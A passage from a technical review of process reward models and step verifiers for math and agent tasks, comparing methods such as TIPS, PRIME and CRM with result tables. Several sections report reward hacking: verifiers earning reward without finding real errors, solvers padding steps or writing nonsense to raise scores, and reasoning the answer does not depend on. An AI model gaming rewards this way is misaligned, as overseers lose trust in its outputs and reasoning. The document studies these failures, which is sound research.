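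Their method therefore uses human step labels as well as outcome labels. The step labels are a random 20% of PRM800K. The outcome labels come from AceMath-RM, a dataset of solutions whose answers a program compared with reference answers. A 72-billion-parameter reward model then ranked the solutions, and the dataset includes only those with high-confidence labels. This filter removes some right answers with bad reasoning, so the labels carry slightly more information than a check of the final answer. Each training batch has three outcome-labelled solutions for every step-labelled one.

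They trained several verifiers from Qwen3-4B on these data. "Copied outcome" means every step gets the outcome label of its solution. "Joint training" adds the outcome label as a target for the last step of an ordinary PRM. The averages are over the four parts of ProcessBench.

| Verifier | Human step labels | Outcome labels | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied outcome | no | yes | 37.6 | 73.9 |
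| State propagation, outcome labels only | no | yes | 56.2 | 74.2 |
| State propagation, step labels only | yes | no | 58.3 | 72.0 |
| Ordinary PRM | yes | no | 56.6 | 69.1 |
| Joint training | yes | yes | 61.5 | 73.6 |
| CRM with both kinds of label | yes | yes | 46.3 | 73.4 |
| State propagation, repair switched off | yes | yes | 64.5 | 73.6 |
| State propagation, full | yes | yes | 65.8 | 74.4 |

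The second row is the best evidence that this approach can work. With the same outcome labels, combining the step scores located errors far better than copying the label onto every step (56.2 against 37.6), and almost as well as an ordinary PRM trained on human labels. Fan and colleagues found lower scores for the log-ratio verifier (41.5) and AutoPSV (45.3), which they trained from a similar 4-billion-parameter model on other data. Some of the advantage may come from the filter on the outcome labels. The first two rows differ by only 0.3 points on best-of-N, so that metric barely reflects the improvement in locating errors.

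However, more outcome labels did little to improve error location. Gan and colleagues varied the ratio of step-labelled to outcome-labelled solutions from 1:1 to 1:9. Accuracy in beam search, where the scorer repeatedly chooses which partial solutions to continue, rose from about 69% to above 72%, but ProcessBench F1 stayed roughly level. This would be expected if answers alone only partly determine where an error is, although F1 could also level off for other reasons.

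The size of the improvement over earlier methods is harder to judge. With repair switched off, state propagation uses the same product rule as CRM, and both verifiers trained on the same two kinds of label, yet state propagation scored 64.5 and CRM 46.3. The remaining differences are in how the network computes each score and how the losses use the step labels. CRM was competitive on grade-school problems, with 73.8, but scored 30.7 on OlympiadBench and 24.4 on Omni-MATH. These implementation details seem to matter more here than the choice of combining rule, and a different implementation of CRM might do much better.

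ProcessBench is also a poor test of repair because nothing after the first error affects F1. Unsurprisingly, switching repair off lowered F1 by only 1.3 points. To check the repair scores directly, Gan and colleagues had the language model Qwen3-32B label about 10,000 pairs of neighbouring steps. Repair scores were generally higher where Qwen3-32B judged that a solution had recovered. PRM800K has few human labels after a first error, so the model must learn repair probabilities mainly from outcome labels.

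The repair probability is not always easy to interpret. In a flawless solution to a counting problem, it is between 0.83 and 0.91 for several steps in a row, although there is nothing to repair. A step that looks sound seems to get a high repair probability regardless of what came before it. When a solution does continue from a wrong result, the probability can stay low. In another example, the last step adds 0 to a wrong value and gets a repair probability of 0.005.

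High repair probabilities also weaken the signal from the final answer. The effect of one prefix score on the next is 1 − a(t) − b(t), which has a median of 0.092 in the trained model. The signal that reaches an earlier step is scaled by the product of these effects over all the steps after it. At the median, the factor is 1 for the last step, 0.092 for the one before it and less than 0.01 for the one before that. About a fifth of the steps have an effect of 0.2 or more, so the signal sometimes travels further. Still, when Gan and colleagues stopped the outcome loss from reaching earlier steps, ProcessBench F1 fell from 65.8 to 61.8 and beam search accuracy from 72.2% to 65.5%.

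### Doing without final answers

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, instead of step labels or known final answers. To score the possibility that the first error is at step j, the method puts a plus sign after each earlier step and a minus sign after step j, then adds the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to these signs. For the possibility that the solution has no error, it puts a plus sign after every step.

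The arithmetic is the same as in the product rule. If the model gave the minus sign probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1 in the worked example, the three possible error positions would have probabilities of 0.1, 0.45 and 0.045, and "no error" would have 0.405. If the outcome label is "wrong", "no error" is ruled out and the probabilities of the three positions become 17%, 76% and 8%. Without the label, "no error" is almost as likely as an error at step 2.

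To get better judgments from the language model, Gadetsky and colleagues score many solutions together in one long text, so that each marked solution serves as an example for the next. The joint score can become very high when all the solutions are marked with the same error position, whatever their real errors are, so the method includes a correction for this. They then train a PRM, starting from the same language model, to choose error positions with high joint scores. The training solutions come from PRM800K, without its labels.

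On ProcessBench, the trained PRM was up to 15 percentage points better at finding first errors than the same language model scoring each solution separately. The gains were largest on OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. In best-of-8, it was competitive with PRMs trained on human step labels. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 4.25 hours for a supervised PRM on the same data.

"Unsupervised" here means without human step labels and without checking answers against a key. The language model had learned mathematics from its training text. Gadetsky and colleagues state that its later training didn't include step-level correctness labels, but it may have included rewards for right final answers. Their result makes it likely that a pretrained model can judge many steps before anyone trains it as a verifier. This would also explain how a verifier trained only on outcome labels can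 locate errors better than those labels require. Different ways of dividing blame among the steps can fit the labels equally well, and the verifier's starting knowledge makes it more likely to learn some of them than others.

Without the answers, nothing outside the language model can correct it. If it consistently accepts a false step, scoring many solutions together will tend to repeat the mistake. Knowing that a solution's answer was wrong would at least have shown that there was an error somewhere in the solution.

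## What changes when the verifier reasons in words before it judges?

If a pretrained language model can already judge many steps, one way to use that ability is to have it write out its checks before it gives any score. Most of the verifiers described so far read a solution once and return a number for each step. Fan and colleagues instead use only outcome labels to train a verifier that writes its reasoning before its judgments, a method they call Thinking-Induced Process Supervision (TIPS).

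### How TIPS trains a verifier

The prompt contains a problem and a solution split into numbered paragraphs. The verifier is instructed to write out its reasoning, then label each paragraph 1 or 0, and then label the final answer. A paragraph gets a 1 if it is correct and still valid given the paragraphs before it, and a 0 if it is incorrect, unsupported or dependent on an earlier mistake. This definition of a correct step comes from the prompt and is not enforced by the reward.

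For each training solution, the verifier writes a group of responses. A response gets a reward of 1 if its verdict on the final answer matches the outcome label, and 0 if it doesn't. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. It then applies the same adjustment to every token in the response's reasoning, step labels and verdict, making them more likely if the difference is positive and less likely if it is negative.

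Suppose a five-step solution first goes wrong at step 3 and ends in a wrong answer, and the verifier writes four responses:

| Response | Step labels | Verdict on the answer | Reward | Relative reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | wrong | 1 | +0.25 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | wrong | 1 | +0.25 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | wrong | 1 | +0.25 |
| D | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | right | 0 | −0.75 |

Only A locates the error, but training strengthens A, B and C equally. Other solutions can correct C's habit, because a verifier that often objects to the first step will also reject solutions with right answers and lose reward. B's habit is harder to correct, because a verifier that works out the answer itself, compares it with the solution's and blames the last step when they differ would get every verdict right. Training rewards careful checking only to the extent that it leads to better verdicts.

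Fan and colleagues expect that a verifier that reasons in words will usually check the solution's steps, much as Uesato and colleagues argued in 2022 that recognising correct steps is easier than computing the answer internally. As evidence that a model can do this before any training as a verifier, they describe a 4-billion-parameter model that was asked to check a solution claiming that 0 raised to a huge power is 1. It rejected the answer because the solution had misapplied the rule for a power of 0.

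Training used a single pass over 3,200 solutions to MATH training problems in batches of 32, or about 100 updates. At test time, the first step labelled 0 is the predicted first error. This avoids having to choose a threshold, a choice that complicates comparisons between other step scorers. To choose among several solutions, the verifier discards those whose answers it judges wrong and picks the one with the highest average step label.

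### Results on mathematics

Fan and colleagues started from two versions of Qwen3-4B. The instruct version writes fairly short reasoning, while the thinking version was built to reason at length before answering. The table gives F1 on ProcessBench. The last three rows are proprietary models that they prompted but did not train.

| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
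| Instruct, untrained | 64.8 | 68.7 | 63.6 | 58.1 | 63.8 |
| Instruct, TIPS | 84.6 | 82.6 | 74.5 | 69.0 | 77.7 |
| Thinking, untrained | 52.1 | 70.1 | 59.5 | 59.4 | 60.3 |
| Thinking, TIPS | 89.5 | 87.7 | 83.5 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| Claude-4.7-Opus | 85.3 | 82.9 | 75.7 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | 89.8 | 84.6 | 74.1 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The trained thinking model beat every trained PRM in the comparison, including ones with 72 billion parameters. It still scored lower than o1-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. The strongest prompted judge after o1-mini, an untrained 30-billion-parameter thinking model from the Qwen3 family, isn't in this table. It scored 80.3, which Fan and colleagues report only in an appendix.

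The untrained thinking model scored lower on grade-school problems (52.1 on GSM8K) than on competition problems (70.1). A lack of mathematical ability is an unlikely explanation, since the model solved 80% of its attempts at the 2026 AIME. It may have objected to harmless steps or applied a stricter definition of an error than the ProcessBench annotators did, but Fan and colleagues don't break the score down. After about 100 training updates, its GSM8K score rose by 37.4 points, more than on any harder set.

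The Omni-MATH result gives some evidence that the verifier does more than compare answers. ProcessBench has 500 Omni-MATH solutions with right answers, and 259 of them (51.8%) contain a flawed step. A verifier that only checked answers would pass all 259. If the set also has 500 solutions with wrong answers, each containing an error, such a verifier could locate at most 500 of the 759 errors, and its F1 could be no higher than 79.4 even if it made no other mistakes. The trained thinking model scored 80.0 and surely made other mistakes, so it must have found many flawed steps in solutions whose outcome label would have been "right".

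In TIPS, the verdict and the step labels are separate outputs, so a verifier can label a step 0 and still earn the reward by calling the final answer right. Under the product rule, a right answer raises the scores of all the steps, including the bad ones.

The models improved much less at selection than at locating errors. On the best-of-8 test, the instruct model went from 71.6% to 72.8% and the thinking model from 72.8% to 73.3%. Both untrained models already beat the best rollout-trained verifier in the comparison (69.2%).

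Two PhD-level annotators also read the instruct model's feedback on 60 ProcessBench solutions. The model located the first error in 47 of them and explained it accurately in 38 of those 47, so about one in five correct locations came with a wrong explanation. The sample is small, and the share of the 60 solutions with both a correct location and an accurate explanation, 63%, has a standard error of about six percentage points.

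### What the information bound does and doesn't guarantee

Fan and colleagues support the method with a theorem about information, measured in bits. Let D be the true outcome label, Y the true step labels and Z the reasoning that the verifier writes. Let R be the verifier's internal representation of the problem and solution before it starts writing, and e the share of its verdicts that are wrong. Then

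I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − h(e) − H(D | Y, R).

The left side is how much the written reasoning reveals about the steps beyond what R already contained. On the right, H(D | R) is the difficulty of verification, or the uncertainty about the outcome before any writing. The second term, h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e), grows with the verdict's error rate. The last term is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even for someone who knew which steps were correct.

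The verifier computes its verdict from R and Z, so by Fano's inequality, the uncertainty about the outcome given both is at most h(e), which is small if the verdict is usually right. R alone leaves uncertainty H(D | R), so Z must provide at least H(D | R) − h(e) of further information about the outcome. At most H(D | Y, R) of that information can concern the outcome without concerning the steps, so the rest must be about the steps.

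Fan and colleagues argue that the last term is small in mathematics, because step correctness nearly determines whether the answer is right. Whether this holds depends on the problems. Suppose half of the solutions have right answers, every wrong-answer solution contains an error, and right-answer solutions contain a flawed step as often as ProcessBench annotators found. Suppose also that R gives no information about the outcome, so that H(D | R) is 1 bit, its maximum.

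| Problems | Right answers with a flawed step | Last term, at most | Guaranteed bits if 5% of verdicts are wrong | Guaranteed bits if 10% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% | 0.70 | 0.01 | none |

The true last term could be smaller, because the pattern of errors gives more information about the outcome than whether there is an error. But the theorem may guarantee almost nothing on Olympiad-level problems, even though the trained verifiers did well on them.

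The assumption about difficulty has a deeper flaw. The problem and solution together determine whether the answer is right, and Shannon entropy ignores the effort needed to work it out. If R preserved their full text, H(D | R) would therefore be 0 however hard the problem was, and the bound would guarantee nothing. Fan and colleagues justify the assumption by pointing out that a single pass through the network isn't enough to verify hard solutions. That is probably true, but it is a limit on computation, which the theorem doesn't account for. A version that counted only the information a model can extract with limited computation would fit their argument better.

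Even where the bound applies, it doesn't establish that the verifier locates errors. It guarantees at most one bit of information, because an outcome label carries no more than that. Naming the first error in a nine-step solution, or saying that there is none, can take up to log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. If an answer is right exactly when every step is valid, reasoning that consists only of "this answer is wrong" already satisfies the bound, because it implies that some step is flawed.

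The theorem also concerns the written reasoning, not the step labels that follow it, so a verifier could describe the mistake correctly and then label the wrong paragraph. The bound is best read as an account of when the method should fail, which is when the outcome is easy to guess without checking, when training doesn't improve the verdicts, or when step correctness is only weakly related to the outcome.

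### Smaller gains on agent tasks

The last of those conditions describes software agents, which work through a task by calling tools such as search engines and command lines. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 agent runs in which people labelled each of 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or incorrect. Two annotators labelled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps (kappa 0.767). Some of the team also worked on TIPS. The main measure of error location, first-error accuracy, is the share of runs in which the verifier finds the first incorrect step or correctly reports that there is none.

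For this test, Fan and colleagues trained TIPS verifiers on 2,905 separate agent runs and report gains of 2.5 to 5.4 points. But the untrained models score higher in the earlier *AgentProcessBench* results, which probably used a different prompt.

| Verifier | Untrained, in *AgentProcessBench* | Untrained, in the TIPS experiments | TIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, instruct | 44.4 | 42.5 | 45.0 |
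| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 44.4 | 43.7 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 46.0 | 41.5 | 46.0 |

Against the higher baselines, the gains are 0.6, 4.7 and 0 points. Comparing within one set of experiments is a fairer test of the effect of training, since only the training differs. But the gap between the two sets of baselines is as large as the training gain for the 8B model and about three-quarters of it for the instruct model. If the prompt caused that gap, much of the gain for those two models may have come from training them to compensate for the prompt.

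Fan and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to the looser connection between steps and outcomes. An agent can fail because it skipped a necessary action or gathered too little evidence, in which case no step it took is clearly wrong. The human labels support this. Annotators judged 64.3% of the steps correct in failed runs on BFCL, a tool-calling benchmark, and 12.4% of the steps incorrect in successful runs on GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks. A verdict of "failed" therefore gives the verifier little incentive to identify the right step.

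Labels on the steps seem to help more in this setting. In the *AgentProcessBench* experiments, reinforcement learning that rewarded correct step labels on 800 runs raised step accuracy on the other 200 from 55.3% to 74.6%. Step accuracy isn't directly comparable with first-error accuracy. The benchmark has five runs for each task, so if the researchers split the runs at random, most of the tasks in the held-out runs also appeared in training.

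*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) uses step labels too. Its verifier, Scout, first learns to imitate written analyses that agree with the known labels, then trains by reinforcement learning on its own analyses. Rewarding only analyses in which every step label is right gave almost no learning signal. A verifier that independently labels each of ten steps with 80% accuracy would get all ten right only 11% of the time. Rewarding only the outcome verdict avoids this problem because there is just one label to get right, but it gives no credit for locating the failure correctly.

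### Training without the written reasoning

To test whether the reasoning matters, Fan and colleagues changed the prompt so that the instruct model gave its labels immediately.

| | With written reasoning | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench F1 before training | 63.8 | 47.5 |
| Change in ProcessBench F1 | +13.9 | +0.7 |
| Change in outcome accuracy | +17.6 | −5.6 |
| Average response length, in tokens | 1,829 | 48 |
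| Entropy of the responses | 0.31 | 0.002 |

In the first row, writing out the reasoning improved the result by 16.3 points even without training. The second row is weaker evidence than it looks. Entropy measures how much the sampled responses vary. If 0.002 is the average per token, a 48-token response has a total entropy of about 0.1, and nearly all the responses in a group would be identical. They would then earn the same reward, so their relative rewards would be 0 and GRPO would have nothing to learn from. Fan and colleagues also conclude that the labels-only version received little effective learning signal.

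The ablation therefore shows that this training algorithm needs written reasoning, since without it the responses hardly differ. Outcome labels may still improve a verifier that writes nothing. Gan and colleagues' state-propagation model, which also starts from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, reached 56.2 on ProcessBench with outcome labels and no written reasoning, though it trained on far more data.

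Writing about 1,800 tokens per solution also makes the verifier slower. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists higher latency among the main drawbacks of verifiers that generate text.

### Better verdicts and worse step labels

When Fan and colleagues trained a verifier from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its outcome accuracy rose quickly, but its ProcessBench F1, which measures how well it judges individual steps, peaked early and then fell. A version of the same model that had first learned to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, improved on both measures and then levelled off.

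Fan and colleagues suggest that the weaker model learned to predict whether a solution was wrong without finding the error. The reward permits this, as response B in the example showed, so only the model's existing tendencies keep the step labels tied to the verdict. They propose stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and responses start to get shorter. This needs no step labels, and they report that it reduced the problem in their experiments. The stopping rule would not protect a model whose responses stayed long while its step labels got worse.

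For three other models, the reported correlations between outcome accuracy and step-level performance over the course of training are 0.78 to 1.00. Any two measures that both rise during training will correlate strongly, so these correlations are weak evidence that one improvement caused the other.

DeepSeek met a similar problem with mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to analyze a proof in writing and then score the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. The reward depended on how close the score was to an expert's. They found that the verifier could earn the full reward on a flawed proof while describing errors that the proof didn't contain.

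Their remedy was to train a second model, a meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of the analyses. It checks whether the reported errors exist and justify the score. Adding its rating to the reward raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, with no change in the accuracy of the scores. The quality of the analyses can therefore vary even when the scores are equally accurate. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the meta-verifier that measured the quality was also part of the reward.

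### Does outcome training teach step checking or draw it out?

The TIPS results could mean that outcome training teaches the verifier to check steps, or that it brings out an ability the base model already had but didn't use reliably.

The small size of the training set favours the second reading. Each outcome label carries at most one bit, so 3,200 labels carry at most 400 bytes. That is enough to select among ways of checking the model already has, but hardly enough to teach it mathematics. The training method also favours this reading, because GRPO makes some of the model's own responses more likely than others, so good checking has to appear in some of them before training can strengthen it.

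Fan and colleagues tested a related explanation, that TIPS improves step checking by making the model better at solving problems. They compared ProcessBench F1 with accuracy on the 2026 AIME. The "solver training" row gives results for the instruct model after reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers to about 17,000 other problems.

| Model | AIME 2026 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B instruct, untrained | 53.3% | 63.8 |
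| Qwen3-4B instruct, solver training | 55.8% | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-4B instruct, TIPS | 53.3% | 77.7 |
| GooseReason-4B-Instruct | 62.5% | 72.7 |
| Qwen3-4B thinking, untrained | 80.0% | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B thinking, TIPS | 80.8% | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-30B thinking, untrained | 86.7% | 80.3 |

TIPS raised F1 by 13.9 and 24.9 points and left problem solving almost unchanged, which rules out better problem solving as the main cause. The solver-trained model is a weak control, though, because its training barely worked. Its 2.5-point gain on the AIME is three more right answers out of 120 (30 problems with four attempts each), and its score on a second competition fell. GooseReason beat the untrained instruct model by 9.2 points on the AIME but scored 3.1 points lower on the second competition, so it isn't clearly the better solver, yet it is the better checker by 8.9 points. However, Liu and colleagues find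 that how well a model judges when prompted is closely related to how well it reasons. In *AgentProcessBench*, models that judged outcomes better also labelled steps better, with a correlation of 0.81 and no training.

The table also fits the idea that the ability to check steps was there before training. The two untrained thinking models are 6.7 points apart on the AIME but 20 points apart on ProcessBench. The smaller one can solve hard problems, so its low F1 probably reflects how it responded to the checking task more than its ability to check steps.

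Phan, Nguyen and colleagues provide more direct evidence in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). They inserted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of four open models and let them continue. On grade-school problems, the three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases, even though the written reasoning never corrected the mistake. The effect persisted on newly written problems that the models couldn't have memorised.

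Phan and colleagues then computed the average difference between the model's internal activity in these recoveries and in ordinary runs. Adding this difference to the model's activity while it checked ProcessBench solutions raised error-detection accuracy by about 5% without changing its weights, and subtracting it lowered accuracy. So the model already had part of the ability to find errors but underused it. The 5% gain is much smaller than the 24.9 F1 points that TIPS added to the thinking model, but there is no reason to think that one fixed adjustment would bring out everything the model can do.

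The case for teaching rests mainly on an older, independent method. In *RL Tango* (2025), researchers at MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab alternated between training a solver and training a written-reasoning verifier, using 455,000 mathematics problems. The verifier's reward depended on its verdict, with a bonus for following a format that required it to justify every step. Early in training, most of the solver's answers were wrong, and the verifier began answering "wrong" every time. Giving more weight to the rarer correct solutions fixed this.

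The finished verifier scored 43.9 on ProcessBench. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 32.6 when prompted, but the verifier started from the base version of that model, so this isn't an exact before-and-after comparison. The result supports TIPS's general finding that rewarding verdicts can improve step labels. It also contrasts with Fan and colleagues' failure case, which started from a closely related model. The format bonus or the constantly changing solver may have prevented the same decline, but no experiment tested their effects separately.

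*RL Tango* also used a toy task, joining the last letters of a list of words, for which a program can label every step. The verifier's step F1 rose along with its outcome F1. When the researchers kept the solver fixed, the verifier soon stopped improving. This suggests it was learning from new kinds of solutions and not only using an ability it already had, at least for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a simple task.

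TIPS seems mostly to draw out an ability the verifier already has, and the larger gains in the thinking model fit this view. Sampling many responses from the untrained verifier would test this directly. If it sometimes finds the same errors as the trained verifier, training has mainly made good checking more frequent. Fan and colleagues don't report this test.

The difference matters for errors that the base model never notices. If every response in a group accepts the same false step and judges the wrong answer correct, they all get a reward of 0. Their relative rewards are then also 0, so the verifier learns nothing from the group even though the outcome label was correct.

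## Do these step scores hold up as training rewards and outside mathematics?

Researchers can also use step scores to train the solver by rewarding it for each step that scores well. Cui, Yuan and colleagues did this with log-ratio scores in their PRIME method, described in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*. Reinforcement learning on final answers already produces the outcome labels that a log-ratio verifier needs.

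### One iteration of PRIME

Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on 230,000 worked solutions and made three copies of it. One copy is the solver, one is the verifier's trained model P, and one stays fixed as the reference model R. P and R are identical at the start, so every token scores 0. Each iteration then goes as follows:

1. The solver writes four solutions to each of 256 problems in mathematics and programming.
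2. A program grades the solutions. A mathematics solution gets 1 or 0, and a program gets the share of tests it passes.
3. A filter drops the problems that the solver gets right too often or too rarely.
4. P and R give each token of the remaining solutions its log-ratio score, with β = 0.05.
5. P trains on the grades with the cross-entropy loss.
6. The solver trains on a signal that combines the grades with the token scores.

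The signal for a token has two parts. The first is the solution's grade minus the average grade of the other three solutions, and it is the same for every token in the solution. If two of the four solutions are right, each right one gets 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 and each wrong one gets −0.67. The second part, which differs between tokens, adds up the log-ratio scores from that token to the end of the solution, after subtracting an average taken from the other three solutions.

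### How much of the gain comes from the steps?

Cui and colleagues added the log-ratio scores to four standard training algorithms. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics and two programming benchmarks after 240 training steps.

| Algorithm | Outcome reward only | With PRIME | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO (PRIME's default) | 38.1 | 41.0 | 2.9 |
| REINFORCE | 36.0 | 37.8 | 1.8 |
| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 | 1.7 |
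| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 | 3.6 |

The paper gives the first average as 36.9, but the seven scores beside it average 38.1, so either the average or one of the scores is a misprint. With 36.9, the gain would be 4.1 points. The main reported improvement, 15.1 points, compares PRIME after 592 steps with the solver before any reinforcement learning, so it includes any gain that training on final answers alone would have produced. PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% of the steps that training on final answers alone needed, although each PRIME step also trains a second model.

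These gains don't show that the individual step scores are accurate, and another of Cui and colleagues' experiments helps to explain why. Let G be the solution's grade, S the verifier's score for the whole solution, and Q(t−1) its score for the prefix before step t. Without discounting, the log-ratio scores from step t to the end add up to S − Q(t−1). They compared two ways of using the verifier with REINFORCE:

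- as a baseline, with the signal G − Q(t−1), which averaged 36.6
- as a reward, with the signal G + S − Q(t−1), which averaged 37.8

Q(t−1) is already fixed when the solver writes step t. Subtracting it changes how noisy the updates are, but not their average direction. The two signals differ only by S, the score for the whole solution, and adding S accounts for 1.2 of the 1.8 points gained over plain REINFORCE. Cui and colleagues conclude that PRMs work better than value models in reinforcement learning. The algebra suggests a narrower conclusion, that the solver benefited from a finer-grained score for its complete solutions. The verifier could have divided that score among the steps quite wrongly without changing the average update. (PRIME's default version also subtracts an average at every token, which adds a term for length.)

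In a later rerun, Zhang and colleagues found a smaller benefit from PRIME when they trained a similar solver on a different set of problems. PRIME averaged 44.5% over six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.7% for training on final answers alone. It was 5 points better on MATH and 9.2 points worse on Minerva Math. Zhang and colleagues were comparing PRIME with their own method, conditional reward modelling (CRM), and may not have tuned PRIME as carefully.

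### Why training is a harder test than ranking

In best-of-N, the verifier scores solutions that the solver normally writes. Training on its scores changes what the solver writes, so text that the verifier overrates can become common even if it was too rare to matter among eight samples.

Suppose half of a solver's solutions are right and score 0.9, and almost all the others are wrong and score 0.3. One in 10,000 is repetitive nonsense that scores 0.99. Best-of-8 would come across the nonsense on only 0.08% of problems. Now train the solver to maximise the score, with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. The best it can do is

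new probability ∝ original probability × exp(score/λ),

where a smaller λ means a weaker penalty.

| Penalty | Average score | Nonsense | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.60 | 0.01% | 50% |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.05% | 99.7% |
| λ = 0.01 | 0.96 | 62% | 38% |
| λ = 0.005 | 0.99 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

The average score rises all the way down the table, while accuracy rises and then collapses.

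In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) saw this pattern in ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks by typing commands. The verifier learned from rollouts, and a 3-billion-parameter agent trained on its scores. After 400 training steps, the agent's success rate began to fall, eventually dropping from 82% to 70%, while its step scores on validation tasks kept rising. Choudhury also trained several verifiers on different parts of the data to try to detect the problem, but all their scores kept rising too.

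In mathematics, *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that solvers trained on step scores wrote nonsensical text or unnecessary steps. Extra steps can increase the reward when it is a sum of positive scores. For example, five sound steps at 0.9 add up to 4.5, while twenty empty ones at 0.5 add up to 10. The paper's remedies were to clip the rewards and keep their total bounded. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the same weakness in adding up imperfect step scores, and a method, PURE, designed to avoid it. PURE values a step by the lowest score from that point on, so extra steps can't raise the total.

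Zhang and colleagues tested several of these rewards without also checking the final answer. With a rollout-trained PRM, its scores rose quickly, but solutions became long and repetitive and accuracy fell. The final model averaged 36.9% over the six benchmarks, below the 43.7% from training on answers alone. PURE averaged 42.2% without the answer check and 46.7% with it.

CRM reached 48.5% without the answer check, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the explicit link between its step scores and the outcome. A simpler possible explanation is that padding can't raise CRM's total reward, because the reward for each step is never positive. That reward is ln(1 − h(t)), where h(t) is the estimated chance that the step goes wrong.

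The CRM paper also cites a theorem on potential-based reward shaping, which states that rewarding a solver for changes in a measure of progress doesn't change which solver is best. But the theorem requires the measure to end at the same value for every solution, and CRM's ends at ln S(T), the logarithm of its predicted chance of a right answer. Without an answer check, training therefore pushes the solver to raise the verifier's prediction, and the theorem doesn't rule out exploitation. CRM also learned from rollout-based error positions, so its result isn't evidence that outcome labels alone would work.

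Search puts more pressure on a verifier than ranking finished solutions does, but less than training. In Zhang and colleagues' beam search on MATH with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the log-ratio verifier's accuracy was 49.5% with 4 samples, 54.2% with 20 and 52.6% with 100. An outcome reward model's accuracy rose from 51.9% with 4 samples to 60.7% with 100. In their best-of-N test on MATH with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the log-ratio verifier had been slightly better than the outcome reward model.

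### Fixed and updated verifiers

Cui and colleagues compared PRIME's verifier, which starts with no information about correctness, with one that had already trained on 500,000 additional solutions. They ran the pretrained verifier with and without updates during training, then paired right and wrong solutions and measured how often each verifier's scores separated them correctly.

The fixed verifier started with high accuracy but gradually got worse as the solver changed, while both updated verifiers got better. PRIME's own verifier led to the highest training reward and test accuracy, even though it had no pretraining. Cui and colleagues suspect this is because it had trained only on the solver's own solutions. Rescoring each batch after the verifier's update made the verifier more accurate but hardly changed the training reward.

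Choudhury updated the verifier in rounds, using fresh rollouts from the latest agent each time. Success on unfamiliar tasks rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, then 85.8%, then 88.1%. Success levelled off within each round, and a new verifier allowed further gains.

Uesato and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary experiments that retraining the verifier made no significant difference for their fine-tuned solver. Their method probably optimized the solver much less strongly against the verifier. The solver learned to imitate the best of 96 sampled solutions for at most five rounds, and each round restarted from the same fine-tuned parameters. How often a verifier needs updating therefore seems to depend on how far training moves the solver from its starting point.

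Updating the verifier also corrects only the mistakes that the outcome label exposes. If the verifier overrates nonsense that leads to a wrong answer, the label is 0 and the update lowers the score. If it overrates a flawed step in a solution that reaches the right answer, the label is 1 and the update can raise the score further.

### Reasoning that the answer doesn't depend on

An outcome reward also lets the solver write reasoning that doesn't affect its answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, rewarding only their final answers. They used 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises that a program can grade. Their main results are for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

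They defined two measures. Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) measures how much the model's answer changes when its reasoning is cut short. They cut the reasoning after each token, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the probability of its original answer. CIR is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are, between this probability and the one after the full reasoning. If the probability is 0.1 throughout the first half of the reasoning and 0.9 throughout the second, CIR is about 0.18 with natural logarithms, and if it is 0.9 from the beginning, CIR is 0.

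Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) tests whether someone else could follow the reasoning to an answer. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the text and have another model, GPT-4o-mini, answer twice, once with the question and once with the reasoning alone. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

Training lowered CIR on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On a matrix-manipulation task, accuracy rose while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan that never worked out the intermediate matrices.

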